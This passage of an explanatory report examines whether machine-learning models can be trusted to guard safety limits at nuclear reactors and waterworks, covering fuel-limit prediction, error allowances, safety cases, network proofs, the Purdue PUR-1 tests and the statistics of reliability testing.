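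A learned model may also detect trouble earlier than a trip circuit, which acts only when one quantity reaches its set point. By comparing many readings, the model might detect hours before then that they are no longer consistent with each other.

The third argument is that remote monitoring could save money. Stylianos Chatzidakis, who leads much of the work on Purdue's research reactor, PUR-1, says in Purdue University's *At Indiana's only nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* that one distant control room could monitor several reactors and so cut their running costs. An example with invented numbers shows why this matters for very small reactors. A reactor that produces 1 megawatt of electricity all year and sells it at $100 per megawatt-hour earns about $876,000. Staffing one control room position day and night takes about five people, who would cost $750,000 a year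 at $150,000 each. The NRC's proposed Part 57 would let one operator oversee several reactors, but a person or an automated system would still have to detect problems at each one.

### Fuel limits at boiling-water reactors

The best real example of using machine learning to estimate a safety margin comes from US boiling-water reactors. Operators track the ratio of the heat each short length of fuel rod gives off to the maximum allowed. The highest ratio in the core must stay below 1.00, or the metal tube around the fuel could fail.

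When engineers plan a fuel cycle, they calculate the ratio with a simulator alone. Once the reactor is running, the monitoring system corrects the simulator with readings from neutron detectors in the core. The gap between the planned and corrected values varies unpredictably, so planners leave extra margin. Too much margin wastes fuel, and too little may force the plant to lower its power mid-cycle.

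Tunga, Mueterthies and Nistor (2026), in *A Methodology for Thermal Limit Bias Predictability through Artificial Intelligence*, trained a neural network to predict the corrected values from the simulator's output. They had records of 11 fuel cycles at one large reactor. In each of five trials, they set aside one of the latest cycles, trained the network on the others and tested it on the cycle they had set aside.

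| Test cycle | Average gap, simulator | Average gap, network | Largest gap, simulator | Largest gap, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.034 | 0.010 | 0.074 | 0.036 |
| B | 0.029 | 0.010 | 0.074 | 0.037 |
| C | 0.039 | 0.010 | 0.088 | 0.045 |
| D | 0.051 | 0.016 | 0.092 | 0.034 |
| E | 0.045 | 0.008 | 0.081 | 0.040 |

The network cut the average gap by 72% and the largest gap by 52%. The largest gap matters more for a safety limit, because fuel can fail on the worst day of a cycle even if the average day is fine. The test was a little easier than real planning, because in most of the five runs the training data would have included later cycles, which a planner never has. The network did well on cycle E, which was still in progress at the time and so comes closest to a real forecast.

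The "correct" answers in these tests are calculated partly from the readings of detectors that drift. Slides by the developer, Blue Wave AI Labs (published by Idaho National Laboratory), give an example from a plant where the official ratio had climbed to 0.975 and looked likely to reach its limit within two weeks. Blue Wave's model estimated the ratio at about 0.92. The company ranked the detectors from most to least suspect, and bypassing seven of them lowered the official value to 0.955. Staff then recalibrated the detectors with a movable probe, and the value fell to 0.92. This is probably the Limerick 2 episode.

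An independent probe showed that the model was right and the official reading was wrong, which strengthens the supporters' case. But the model's answer was also the less cautious of the two. If it had been wrong, the reactor would have been closer to its limit than staff believed.

The risk of using a learned estimate depends largely on whether a plant uses it to add caution or to remove it. If a model may only order extra power reductions and the conventional trip stays in place, its mistakes cost money and perhaps cause some needless shutdowns. If staff use a model to discount a high reading or plan with a thinner margin, its mistakes can cause the harm that the limit exists to prevent. Most of the commercial value lies in this second use. Tunga, Mueterthies and Nistor want plants to be able to reduce their margins, and a manager at the power company Constellation says in Blue Wave AI Labs'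 *AI Accelerates Nuclear Industry Resurgence, Sparks 2nd Major Innovation Award* that the model helps engineers order the right amount of fuel. The published accounts describe a tool for planning and diagnosis, while the conventional monitoring system still guards the limit.

### From an estimate to a permitted margin

To let a model guard the limit, its owner would have to decide how wrong it might be and act as if it were that wrong:

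estimate + error allowance < limit

Suppose the limit is 1.00, the model's estimate is 0.93 and the allowance for error is 0.05. The total is 0.98, so the reactor may keep running. If experience shows that the error can grow by 0.01 a month after each calibration, then after three months the allowance is 0.08 and the total is 1.01. The operator must then recalibrate or lower the power, even though the estimate has not changed. For a quantity that must stay above its limit, such as the CT of chlorinated water, the owner subtracts the allowance instead.

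Choosing the allowance is the difficult part. The largest gap in the five test cycles was 0.045, so an allowance of 0.05 would have covered them all. But the gap is measured from the corrected value, which has its own error. If that error could reach 0.03, the cautious rule is to add the two, which gives 0.93 + 0.045 + 0.03 = 1.005, just over the limit, so the reactor could not run. Engineers often combine independent errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which here gives 0.054 and a total of 0.984, so the reactor could run. The cautious rule seems better here because a network trained on the corrected values will have learned some of their errors too.

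The allowance holds only within the model's training range. *AI Enabled Neutron Flux Measurement and Virtual Calibration in Boiling Water Reactors* (Tunga, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes models that predict what each of a core's 172 neutron detectors should read. The models were trained only on data from 90% of full power or above. If a model guarding a safety limit had the same training range, an operator who responded to its alarm by lowering the power could take the reactor below 90%, where nobody would know how far to trust the next estimate. The owner would need a conventional calculation to take over there.

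The same paper shows how much an error figure depends on the test. One model had an average error of 1.1%, but it used the other detectors' live readings and was tested on data from the same fuel cycles as its training data. The other used planning data and was tested on a cycle missing from its training set, and its average error was 3.0%. An owner who quoted the first figure for a new cycle would probably understate the error. Tunga and colleagues also warn that a new fuel design could change the data substantially.

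These bounds come from normal operation, a weakness that critics also see in the sensor monitoring of 2000. Supporters can partly answer this with laboratory data. In a test rig, experimenters can deliberately exceed the critical heat flux, the heat flow at which a film of steam forms on a fuel rod, so the data include the dangerous region. But Furlong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Deployment of Hybrid ML Models for Critical Heat Flux Prediction*, point out that most purely data-driven models were trained on experiments with simple tubes, perform poorly when data are scarce and are hard to interpret.

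Supporters of this view prefer a hybrid, which keeps an established formula and trains a network only to correct its errors. *Deployment of Traditional and Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction* (2025) reports that such hybrids came much closer to the measurements than two older formulas did alone. Some predictions were still too high, including a cluster between 1,250 and 1,500 kilowatts per square metre. Overpredictions are dangerous because they make the reactor look further from the limit than it is. *Ensembles of physics-enhanced neural networks for the prediction of critical heat flux* (Pedroni, 2025) uses groups of networks to estimate the uncertainty. The owner should widen the allowance if the networks disagree, but even networks that agree may share a mistake, because they learned from the same experiments.

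### A safety case for one function

An error bound supports only one step in a safety case, which is an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A safety case has a main claim, smaller claims that together imply it, and evidence for each smaller claim.

A waterworks that needs a CT of at least 30 might use a learned model to monitor it. The model would estimate CT every minute from the flow, tank level, temperature and chlorine readings. The main claim might be that the monitor stops the supply within five minutes whenever the true CT falls below 30, provided the water is between 2 and 20°C and the flow is within the tested range.

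Suppose the monitor's estimate of CT is never more than 4 too high, and the monitor stops the supply at any estimate below 34. If the true CT is under 30, the estimate must be under 34, so the monitor stops the supply. This argument depends on four smaller claims.

| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate is at most 4 too high | Tests with a tracer in the tank, at many flows and in every season | A flow pattern that no test covered |
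| The monitor recognises conditions outside its range | Trials with extreme readings and with odd combinations of ordinary ones | A combination that looks normal |
| Staff find drift before the error exceeds 4 | Weekly comparison with a separate chlorine test | Invented test results, as at Walkerton |
| Closing the valve is safe and takes under five minutes | Monthly valve tests and a minimum level of stored water | A fire that empties the storage |

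Only the first two claims are mainly about AI, so a reviewer who looked only at the model would miss how the other two could fail.

The University of York's AMLAS method, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is a routine for building the AI part of such a case. It has six stages, in which developers define what the component does within the larger system, write its safety requirements, gather and justify the data, train the model, verify it, and show that it still meets its requirements once installed. Each stage produces part of the argument and the evidence for it. For the CT monitor, the data stage would require the waterworks to explain why its records represent a spring flood, since an accuracy score can easily hide whether they do. But AMLAS doesn't specify how much flood data is enough, and a developer can complete all six stages with weak evidence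 and produce a case that looks much like a good one.

Bloomfield and Rushby developed Assurance 2.0 to make weak evidence easier to see. Anyone writing a case is expected to look for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false, and to record how they dealt with each one. The last column of the table lists a few defeaters. The case should also state a theory of why the evidence supports the claim. For example, a tracer test supports the first claim only if water moves through the tank on other days as it did on the day of the test.

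The main weakness of safety cases is that a coherent one can be wrong. In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) worries that engineers are producing documents without understanding the systems they describe, and that automatic tools will make this worse. People often believe they understand a mechanism until someone asks them to explain it step by step. Bloomfield would have everyone involved in a decision write down what they understand about the system, so that others can challenge it. This is a hard test for a learned guard, because an engineer can explain the table line by line and still be unable to say why the model estimates 36 on a particular morning. Bloomfield and Rushby also argued for trusting learned components as little as possible, so their method is not an endorsement of learned guards.

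### Cases that change with the plant

An ordinary safety case describes the plant as it was when engineers signed the document. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a safety case that software keeps up to date. The software monitors each important assumption. If the plant breaks one, the software marks the claim that relied on it as reopened and attaches the log. Other monitors track a confidence score and reopen a claim when the score falls below a threshold, such as 0.95. After a software update, engineers use the links between claims and evidence to identify which tests they must repeat.

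In the CT case, a month of water at 1°C would reopen the main claim, because the waterworks made no claim for water below 2°C. Reopening the claim when conditions change is better than relying on a document that nobody opens between inspections. But a monitor can check only the assumptions that somebody wrote down, and reopening a claim does not make the water safe. While engineers gather new evidence, the plant must either use another safeguard or stop, and the case should specify which in advance.

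Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the part that works before a system goes into use. Their example is a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store, slows down when radiation passes one threshold and halts at a higher one. They used software that examines every situation a mathematical model of the robot can reach. Their proofs therefore cover the patrolling and stopping rules that engineers wrote, but not a neural network.

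### Proofs about a neural network

Engineers can also prove things about a network itself. A proof can cover every input in a range, while a test shows only what the network does with one set of inputs.

A neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds a constant and, in the commonest design, replaces a negative result with zero. Take a tiny network with a single neuron, *h*, and one output, *y*:

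h = max(0, 2a − b − 0.5)

y = 0.8h + 0.1

Suppose input *a* always lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and input *b* between 0.1 and 0.3. The proof carries these ranges through the network one step at a time.

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| 2a | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| −b | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| 2a − b − 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| h | 0 | 0.6 |
| y | 0.1 | 0.58 |

The output *y* always stays between 0.1 and 0.58 as long as the inputs stay within their permitted ranges. If *y* is a pump setting and any setting up to 0.7 is safe for the pump, no combination of permitted inputs can produce a setting that damages it.

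The same arithmetic gives the maximum effect of a sensor error. If *a* is wrong by 0.01, *y* can change by at most 0.8 × 2 × 0.01, or 0.016. An engineer can add this to the error allowance without running any trials.

The proof doesn't show that *y* is correct. If *y* were an estimate of the fuel ratio, the true value could be 0.9 while the network gave 0.5, and every line of the table would still hold. To prove an estimate correct, engineers need an exact statement of the right answer for each input, and they usually train a network because they have no such statement. The proof also assumes that the inputs stay in range and that the sensors are sound. This kind of proof is most useful for narrower properties that engineers can write down, for example that a higher heat output never lowers the estimate.

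Network size is another difficulty. Carrying ranges forward is quick, but in a larger network the results can be too wide to be useful. Suppose two neurons both output *a*, which can vary by 0.2, and the next step subtracts one from the other. The result is always zero, but the range method treats the two values as independent and gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. Exact methods avoid this by considering which neurons output zero and which don't, but 40 neurons that could do either allow about a trillion patterns. Engineers can often rule out most of these, so an exact proof may be feasible for a small dosing network. Blue Wave's fuel model has about 3.6 million trainable parameters, so proving tight limits over its whole range of inputs would be much harder.

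### What explanations add

Explanation methods are meant to show why a model gave a particular answer. Two common ones, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each input contributed. It is reassuring if a dosing model raised the coagulant dose because of the turbidity reading, but if it responded mainly to the day of the week, staff have found a fault that an accuracy score might have missed. Researchers at Purdue use SHAP to point to the signal behind a suspected attack on the data.

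Lee (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications*, objects that these methods relate inputs to outputs without showing what happens in between. Lee instead looked for the neurons that carry a model's knowledge. After further training a small language model, Gemma 3, on questions and answers about boiling-water reactors, Lee switched off the six neurons in one late layer whose activity had changed most.

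The further training had raised the model's score from 0.027 to 0.150, on a scale that measures how closely its wording matches a reference answer. As Lee notes, the scale doesn't measure whether an answer is true. Switching off all six neurons lowered the score to 0.139. That drop is statistically significant but removes only 9% of the improvement, so most of what the model learned must lie outside those neurons. Switching off one of the six on its own slightly raised the score.

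Lee presents the work as a step towards the traceable software that nuclear rules require, but it is still far from that. A reviewer can trace a requirement through every line of ordinary code that affects the result, whereas these six neurons account for a small part of the model's wording. Even a perfect explanation of one answer would not guarantee later answers. For now, explanations are more useful for finding faults in a model than for showing that it has none, and a plausible explanation can do harm if it persuades staff to skip a check.

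### How much of the Purdue test was AI

The test on PUR-1, which Idaho National Laboratory announced in July 2026, comes closest to a demonstration on a real reactor. The remote link, the automatic control loop and the rod drive had worked without AI before the team added a reinforcement learning model, whose only task was to smooth small fluctuations in power.

The announcement does not report how long the learned model was in control, how closely it held the reactor's power to the target, or whether it did better than the ordinary control loop. Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) describes the learned model as simulating the reactor's physics, but in the laboratory's own account the model ran inside software that does the simulation. The laboratory's account is more plausible, and it means that much of the sophistication was in conventional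 physics software. Because the reactor's own safety systems could overrule everything else, the test supports using AI behind an independent safety system but provides little evidence on whether AI can itself guard a safety limit.

A second Purdue paper, *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026), gives the measurements that the announcement lacks. It describes a simulated copy of the reactor that updates every second. The copy includes a neural network that predicts the pattern of neutrons throughout the core from the positions of the control rods. The team trained the network on about 2,500 runs of a physics simulator. Its predictions differed from the simulator's by 3.6% on average, but by up to 70% in a few places where neutrons are sparse.

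The team then compared the network with measurements from more than 60 small gold foils they had placed at the edge of the core. They worked out from the foils' radioactivity how many neutrons had hit them. The network's average error against the foils was 17.8%, almost five times its error against the simulator. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the network was less accurate near the edge anyway. The simulator's own error at the foils was only 6.75%. If the network were used to guard a safety limit, an error allowance based only on the simulator comparison would be far too small.

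Over a full run from start-up to shutdown, the complete system's predictions of reactor power differed from the instrument readings by 9.2% on average. An error of that size on an estimate of 0.93 is about 0.086, which is more than the margin in the earlier example. Theos and colleagues conclude that checking a model before use is not enough, because conditions move beyond the training data and real sensors are noisier than simulated ones. They recommend regular checks against new data from the reactor. For now, they use the system to support operators, who ask it for a prediction before moving a rod.

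A related project shows how learned models might take on more of the decision. Chatzidakis (2026) describes a system in which one learned model identifies what the reactor is doing, fixed rules limit the actions to consider, and another learned model forecasts the result of each. A scoring system then rules out any action forecast to break a safety constraint and picks the best of the rest. The fixed rules are a real guard, but the final check is weaker because it depends on the learned forecast. If the forecast is wrong, a dangerous action can get a good score.

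### ADANES and the simulated reactors

China's plan is much broader. In July 2026 the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented ADANES, the Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System, at a conference in Shanghai. *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?* (Zaremba, 2026), drawing on a China Daily report, describes five layers in the system's AI: shared data, models of the physics, control of equipment, coordination between AI agents, and "continuous evolution". The plan covers the plant's whole life, from design to maintenance, and China is also preparing a platform for verifying the engineering.

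Zaremba describes an ambitious system in ADANES but gives no test results to show that it is safe. The last layer would be the hardest to assure because it keeps changing, so its safety case would need constant renewal. The accelerator-driven reactor concept may help, because the core can't sustain a chain reaction without neutrons produced by a particle beam. A simple circuit can stop the reaction by switching off the beam, whatever the AI is doing, but the plant still has to remove the decay heat.

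Most other work on learned reactor control has taken place in simulation. *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) reviews earlier studies, some of them on microreactors, and reports that several learned controllers followed changes in power better than a conventional feedback controller with fixed settings. That is a fairly weak comparison, because engineers can adjust a conventional controller's settings as conditions change. The paper also warns that a model can give plausible numbers and still fail to produce a safe sequence of actions.

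*A multi-domain physical AI agent for operating energy systems* (2026) tests an AI agent on a simulated small reactor that starts at 250 megawatts of heat. Each run lasts 300 seconds, and in every one the simulated change slows the chain reaction, so the power goes down. These runs may show how precisely the agent can reach a lower power, but they can't show what it would do if the power began to rise too fast, which is when an AI guarding a safety limit would have to act.

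Other groups use learning for a smaller part of the task. *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales* (2026) starts with predictive control, in which a program uses a model of the plant to find the best series of actions. This takes a lot of computing, so a network is trained to imitate the program and choose actions faster. Its choices can be checked against the program's, which makes it easier to check than a controller that learned by trial and error. However, the network will also copy any mistake the program makes, and the reactor model in this study is simplified.

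A microreactor controller may not need to learn. Grosvenor and colleagues simulated a 100-kilowatt reactor whose controller turns drums around the core to follow a power schedule while keeping the fuel below a maximum temperature. It predicts the effect of each turn with simplified physics equations, which engineers can inspect. If such a controller can run a small reactor with nobody on site, the owner saves the cost of the crew without using a learned component. The economic argument for giving learned components a safety role would then be much weaker.

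## Whether testing can show that a learned system is reliable enough

Nuclear regulators know of no accepted way to measure how often an AI component will fail. People who want AI to guard safety limits hope to estimate the failure rate by running many tests, most of them simulated, and counting the failures. Critics calculate that this would take more tests than is feasible, and they argue that passing them would prove less about a learned component than about a simpler device.

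### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose a protection system fails with probability *p* on each demand. It passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, and it passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. An unreliable system is unlikely to pass a long series, so a long series of passes is evidence that *p* is small. To claim a pfd of *p* with confidence *C*, engineers need enough tests that a system this unreliable would pass them all with a probability of no more than 1 − *C*:

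(1 − p)^n ≤ 1 − C

n ≥ ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p)

| Pfd claimed | Failure-free tests at 95% confidence | At 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Showing that a system's failure rate is ten times lower takes about ten times as many tests. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more tests.

For a system that acts continuously, the claim is a rate of λ failures an hour. The chance of running for *t* hours without a failure is e^(−λt), so the time needed is:

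t ≥ −ln(1 − C) ÷ λ

SIL 1 allows at most 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour. Showing that a system meets this limit with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 hours of operation, or 34 years, and each higher level takes ten times longer. The learned controller at the ENEOS chemical plant has run for just over four years.

### Four assumptions and how AI strains them

These formulas hold only under four conditions. In slides for EDF Energy, which runs Britain's nuclear power stations, Kuball (2024) lists three: testers draw the tests at random from the situations expected in real use, no test affects another, and testers detect every failure. The fourth is that the software stays the same.

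Failure-free tests can support a much weaker reliability claim if the mix of tests differs from the mix of real demands. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) gives an example in which 3,000 failure-free tests support a probability of failure per demand (pfd) of 0.001 at 95% confidence. Only six of the tests covered one rare class of demand, because it was expected to make up 0.2% of real demands. If its true share is 10.2%, the tests support a pfd of only 0.04, which is 40 times worse. Six passes can't rule out a 39% chance of failure in that class, and 39% of 10.2% is about 4%. Another 300 tests of the rare class would lower the figure to about 0.002.

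A waterworks could make the same mistake with spring floods. A realistic mix of test cases is also harder to build for a learned model, because the model may use dozens of measurements and the tests have to reproduce how they vary together. Developers often take the test data from the same years as the training data, so both may lack the same floods.

Independent tests are easy to arrange for a reactor's protection system, which staff normally reset after each trip. By contrast, a water treatment model that sets doses hourly makes 72 decisions during a three-day flood. If it misjudges that kind of water, most of those decisions will probably be wrong, so together they are closer to one test than to 72 independent ones.

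Testers can easily tell whether a reactor trip has worked, because each simulated accident should end in a trip. Judging a coagulant dose is harder, because nobody knows the single right dose for a given hour, and some effects of a wrong dose take months to appear. Testers who overlook half of all failures at random can compensate by running about twice as many tests, but no number of tests will reveal a kind of failure they always overlook.

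The last assumption causes the most trouble for learned components. Bishop and Povyakalo note that if a protection system fails a test, engineers have to correct the software and restart the tests. Retraining also means restarting the tests, even when nothing has failed, because it can change every weight in a network, and the new version may fail on demands that the old one handled. If staff retrain a dosing model every month and the plant has one severe flood a month, each version faces about one flood before staff replace it.

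Staff can save simulated tests and rerun them on each new version of the model within hours. But if they keep retraining the model until it passes, they have in effect trained it on those tests, and they need new tests to find out how it will handle new demands.

A small neural network may be easier to test than an ordinary program in one respect. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), a study for Britain's Health and Safety Commission, points out that software is discontinuous, so a program can handle one input correctly and fail on an almost identical one. If engineers can prove that a network's output changes only slightly when its inputs do, each test also gives information about nearby inputs. The study nevertheless advises against neural networks in high-integrity systems, because their behaviour can be unpredictable and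 their recommendations hard to validate.

### Waiting for 299 floods

Suppose a waterworks has one severe raw-water event, such as a flood or an algal bloom, each month. To show with 95% confidence that its dosing model will mishandle no more than one such event in 100, the model must handle 299 events without a failure, which would take about 25 years.

| Failure-free years | Events | Pfd supported at 95% confidence |
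|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 60 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 120 | 0.025 |
| 25 | 299 | 0.01 |

If the model failed once and staff left it unchanged, the plant would need 473 events, which would take 39 years. Testing the automatic shut-off that needed a pfd of 0.002 to protect a town would take about 125 years. A plant is also likely to change its sensors, filters or coagulant within 25 years, and the early results would then no longer represent the current plant.

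Several waterworks could combine their test results. If 25 plants ran the same frozen model on similar rivers, they could together record 300 events in a year. K-water has more than enough plants for this, but if it fits each model to local data, it has 43 short records instead of one long one. A storm that floods several rivers at once should also count as fewer events than the number of plants it affects.

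### The limits set out in 1993

Two classic papers from 1993 describe the limits of testing. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

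They also asked whether engineers could save time by fixing faults as they found them and predicting the reliability of the repaired program. For one experimental program, their model predicted that engineers would have to remove 23 faults before it was reliable enough, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Testing is more promising for a waterworks than these results suggest. Butler and Finelli were concerned with rates below one failure in ten million hours, whereas SIL 1 requires one in 100,000 hours or better. They also allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. A model that sets one dose an hour makes about 300,000 decisions in 34 years. If a computer can test each decision in a tenth of a second, it can test them all in just over eight hours. It is harder to produce 34 years of realistic river conditions and judge every dose correctly.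 Butler and Finelli warn that checking the answers often takes much longer than running the program.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer can conclude from failure-free running alone. If a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and the observer has no other knowledge of it, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours is:

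t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After a system has run for any length of time without failing, the chance that it will run that long again without failing is always one half. By this rule, four years without a failure at the ENEOS plant give even odds of another four. An observer who wants even odds of a million hours without failure, but can test for only 1,000, essentially has to believe before the test starts that the system will last a million hours.

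A good record of past products doesn't help much either. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance of success next time is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). So if a model has been retrained ten times and every version was good, the next version has a 92% chance of being good. That might be acceptable for an advisory tool, but a one-in-twelve chance of a bad version is far too high for a protection system.

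Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that the limit on what anyone can claim for software depends on the system and the evidence available. They deny that the 1993 argument set a fixed limit, although later writers often read it that way. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so they thought the main doubts were now about the equipment that generates the tests and the program that judges the results.

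### Sizewell B

The best-known attempt to settle such a question for a real reactor involved Sizewell B, a pressurised-water reactor in Suffolk, England. Its computer-based primary protection system has a required probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.001, and its hard-wired secondary system has a required pfd of 0.0001. If the two failed independently, both would fail on one demand in ten million. The Independent reported at the time that the British Computer Society, in an open letter to the nuclear inspectorate, called the primary system's software too long and complex to be completely reliable.

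Tooley and Stokes (1992), in *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]*, describe plans to test a representative set of the equipment in the second half of that year. Bishop and Povyakalo (2022), in *Optimising the Reliability that can be Claimed for a Software-based System*, report that the system went through 5,000 simulated demands, and that the tests used only one of its four divisions. Using one division matters little if all four run the same software, because they share the same faults. Each test took about five minutes on average, so 5,000 tests would take 17 days of non-stop running. The 46,050 tests needed for a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.0001 would take 160 days.

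The 1998 study implies that the 5,000 demands were not a random sample of real ones. If they had been, and the system had passed them all, they would have supported a probability of failure on demand of 0.001 with 99.3% confidence. Based on the combined evidence from the software's development, analysis of its code, and the tests, the assessors, including the regulator, agreed that it met its target. Other experts thought that statistically representative tests would have justified more confidence in the same figure. Littlewood and colleagues found no objective basis for deciding whether the extra confidence was necessary.

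*Computer Based Safety Systems* (2008), from the British nuclear regulator ONR, treats 0.0001 as the lowest probability of failure on demand (pfd) that anyone can justifiably claim for a computer-based safety system, and suggests about 50,000 failure-free tests to show it at 99% confidence. Without a special justification, the pfd claimed for complex technology should be no lower than about 0.1. That justification needs both evidence that the developers used excellent methods and independent checks on the finished product. Strength in one can make up for some weakness in the other, but both have to be sound.

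A learned component would be weak in the first part, because nobody can trace its behaviour to a specification. The safety argument would therefore have to rely more on testing than it did at Sizewell B, where engineers could also read the code. The protection system at Hinkley Point C, now under construction in Britain, is also conventional software, and ONR (2024) says that testing plays a significant role in the system's safety justification.

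### Simulation and the search for rare failures

Supporters of testing first reply that simulated demands can be run quickly. The University of Bristol's *New statistical testing methods enhance confidence in software for safe nuclear energy* describes a way to estimate reliability by running a system's software on simulated hardware, which could allow many tests to run at once. With 100 copies of the Sizewell B set-up, 46,050 tests would take less than two days.

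Simulated tests can't show how a model handles conditions the simulator can't produce. If 1% of real demands involve such conditions, and the model might fail on all of them, its probability of failure on demand (pfd) could be as high as 0.01 however many simulated tests it passes. For example, the neural network in the digital twin of Purdue's research reactor matched its simulator much more closely than it matched real measurements.

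Simulation probably helps reactors more than waterworks. Reactor designers already keep lists of the events that could start an accident, and they have physics programs to work out what follows. Waterworks often have no accurate simulator and have to build one from past records. If the dosing model learned from the same records, both may be unreliable in conditions the records don't cover.

Testers can also focus on the conditions where failures are most likely. Suppose a model can fail only when a flood and a fouled sensor coincide, which happens in one demand in 1,000. To demonstrate an overall pfd of 0.0001, testers need only show that the model fails on no more than one in ten of these difficult demands. At 95% confidence this takes 29 tests, compared with 29,956 drawn at random from all demands. This reduction depends on both assumptions. If the combination actually occurs in one demand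 in 100, the same 29 tests support a pfd of only 0.001. If the model can also fail in ordinary weather, the tests don't support any overall pfd.

A program can search automatically for inputs that make a model fail. Any failure it finds is useful, because engineers can retrain the model or restrict its use. A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret, because the inputs weren't a random sample. Some faults are also extremely rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

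### Counting what engineers already know

The waterworks calculation gives no credit for anything the engineers know before the first flood. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them count this knowledge while making the least favourable assumptions about everything else. Suppose they are already confident, with probability θ, that the model's pfd is at most ε, and they want to show that it is no worse than a less demanding target, *p*. The method assumes that a good model is only just good enough, with a pfd of exactly ε, and that a bad one is only just worse than *p*, which makes it as hard as possible to expose. After *n* events without a failure, the odds that the model is worse than the target are at most:

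(1 − θ)/θ × [(1 − p)/(1 − ε)]^n

The table applies this to a target of 0.01, with ε = 0.001. It shows how many events would bring the probability of a bad model down to 5%.

| Initial confidence that the pfd is at most 0.001 | Failure-free events needed | Years at one event a month |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 326 | 27 |
| 80% | 173 | 14 |
| 90% | 83 | 7 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

A weak initial belief does not reduce the number of events needed below the simpler method's 299, while a strong enough one makes the trial unnecessary, so most of the argument is about where the initial belief comes from. For conventional software, it can come from a simple design and a careful review of the code. For a learned model, it would have to come from simulation, proofs of narrow properties, or similar models with long records. Critics can fairly say that an 80% belief based on a doubtful simulator is a guess, but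 supporters must at least state the belief as a number, which others can challenge.

### Trials in which the AI has no control

A plant can also run the AI alongside its operators without letting it control anything. During each flood, staff record the dose the model would have chosen and compare it with the dose they used. This gives the plant data from real events without adding risk to the public.

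Such a trial can show that the model agrees with the staff, but where they disagree it may not show which dose was right, because the plant tried only one. If the AI keeps tanks lower or doses nearer the minimum once it takes over, it will also face situations that the operators avoided, so the trial will not represent the conditions it has to handle.

Trial length is also a problem. ENEOS had its AI give advice for six months, and the North American policy on unattended waterworks asks for at least a six-month demonstration. If severe events happen once a month, six months without a failure can't rule out a 39% chance of failure in the next event. A trial of this length can find obvious faults, but it can't support even the 0.1 probability of failure that ONR allows for complex technology without a special justification.

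No developer of a learned component for a reactor or waterworks appears to have published a count of independent, failure-free demands. The same arithmetic can still give a rough idea of the reliability that some recent trials support at 95% confidence.

| Trial | Result | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network for fuel limits at a US reactor | Error below 0.05 in all five test cycles | A 45% chance of a larger error in the next cycle |
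| First direct test at ENEOS | 840 hours with no takeover by staff | One takeover every 12 days |

The fuel network made many predictions in each cycle, but they shared the same fuel and detectors, so it is safer to count cycles than predictions. Even 45% is generous, because the threshold of 0.05 was chosen after the results were known. The systems may be reliable, but these records cannot show it, because a mediocre controller might have produced the same records as a very good one.

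### Results that would change minds

Critics would have good reason to reconsider if an independent team tested one frozen model on 4,603 random simulated demands without a failure, and the model then performed as well in real use as the tests predicted. One such success could be luck, but if 20 different learned components all did the same, the next one would have about a 95% chance of doing so under the 1993 formula. That record would be the first direct evidence that simulated tests predict the real reliability of learned components.

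An early failure should worry supporters just as much. A system with a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.001 has only a 1% chance of failing in its first ten real demands. If a model passed all the tests and then failed that soon, the most likely explanation would be a fault in the simulator or in how testers judged the results. Other models tested the same way would then be in doubt too.

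People who would allow AI only behind an independent safety system require much less of the AI. If the safety system is good enough, they might accept a model that mishandles one severe event in ten. A waterworks could show that level of reliability with 29 events, which would take about two and a half years. They would have to reconsider if records from real plants showed that the safety system tends to fail in the same floods as the model.

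For models that keep learning, the most useful result would be a comparison of many successive versions on new tests. If later versions hardly ever failed on demands that earlier ones had handled, engineers could justify counting some of the earlier test evidence toward a new version. If such failures were common, every update would need a full set of tests, and a plant that depended on the model being reliable could retrain it only rarely.

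## How consumer AI is assured, and whether plant operators can catch an AI's mistakes

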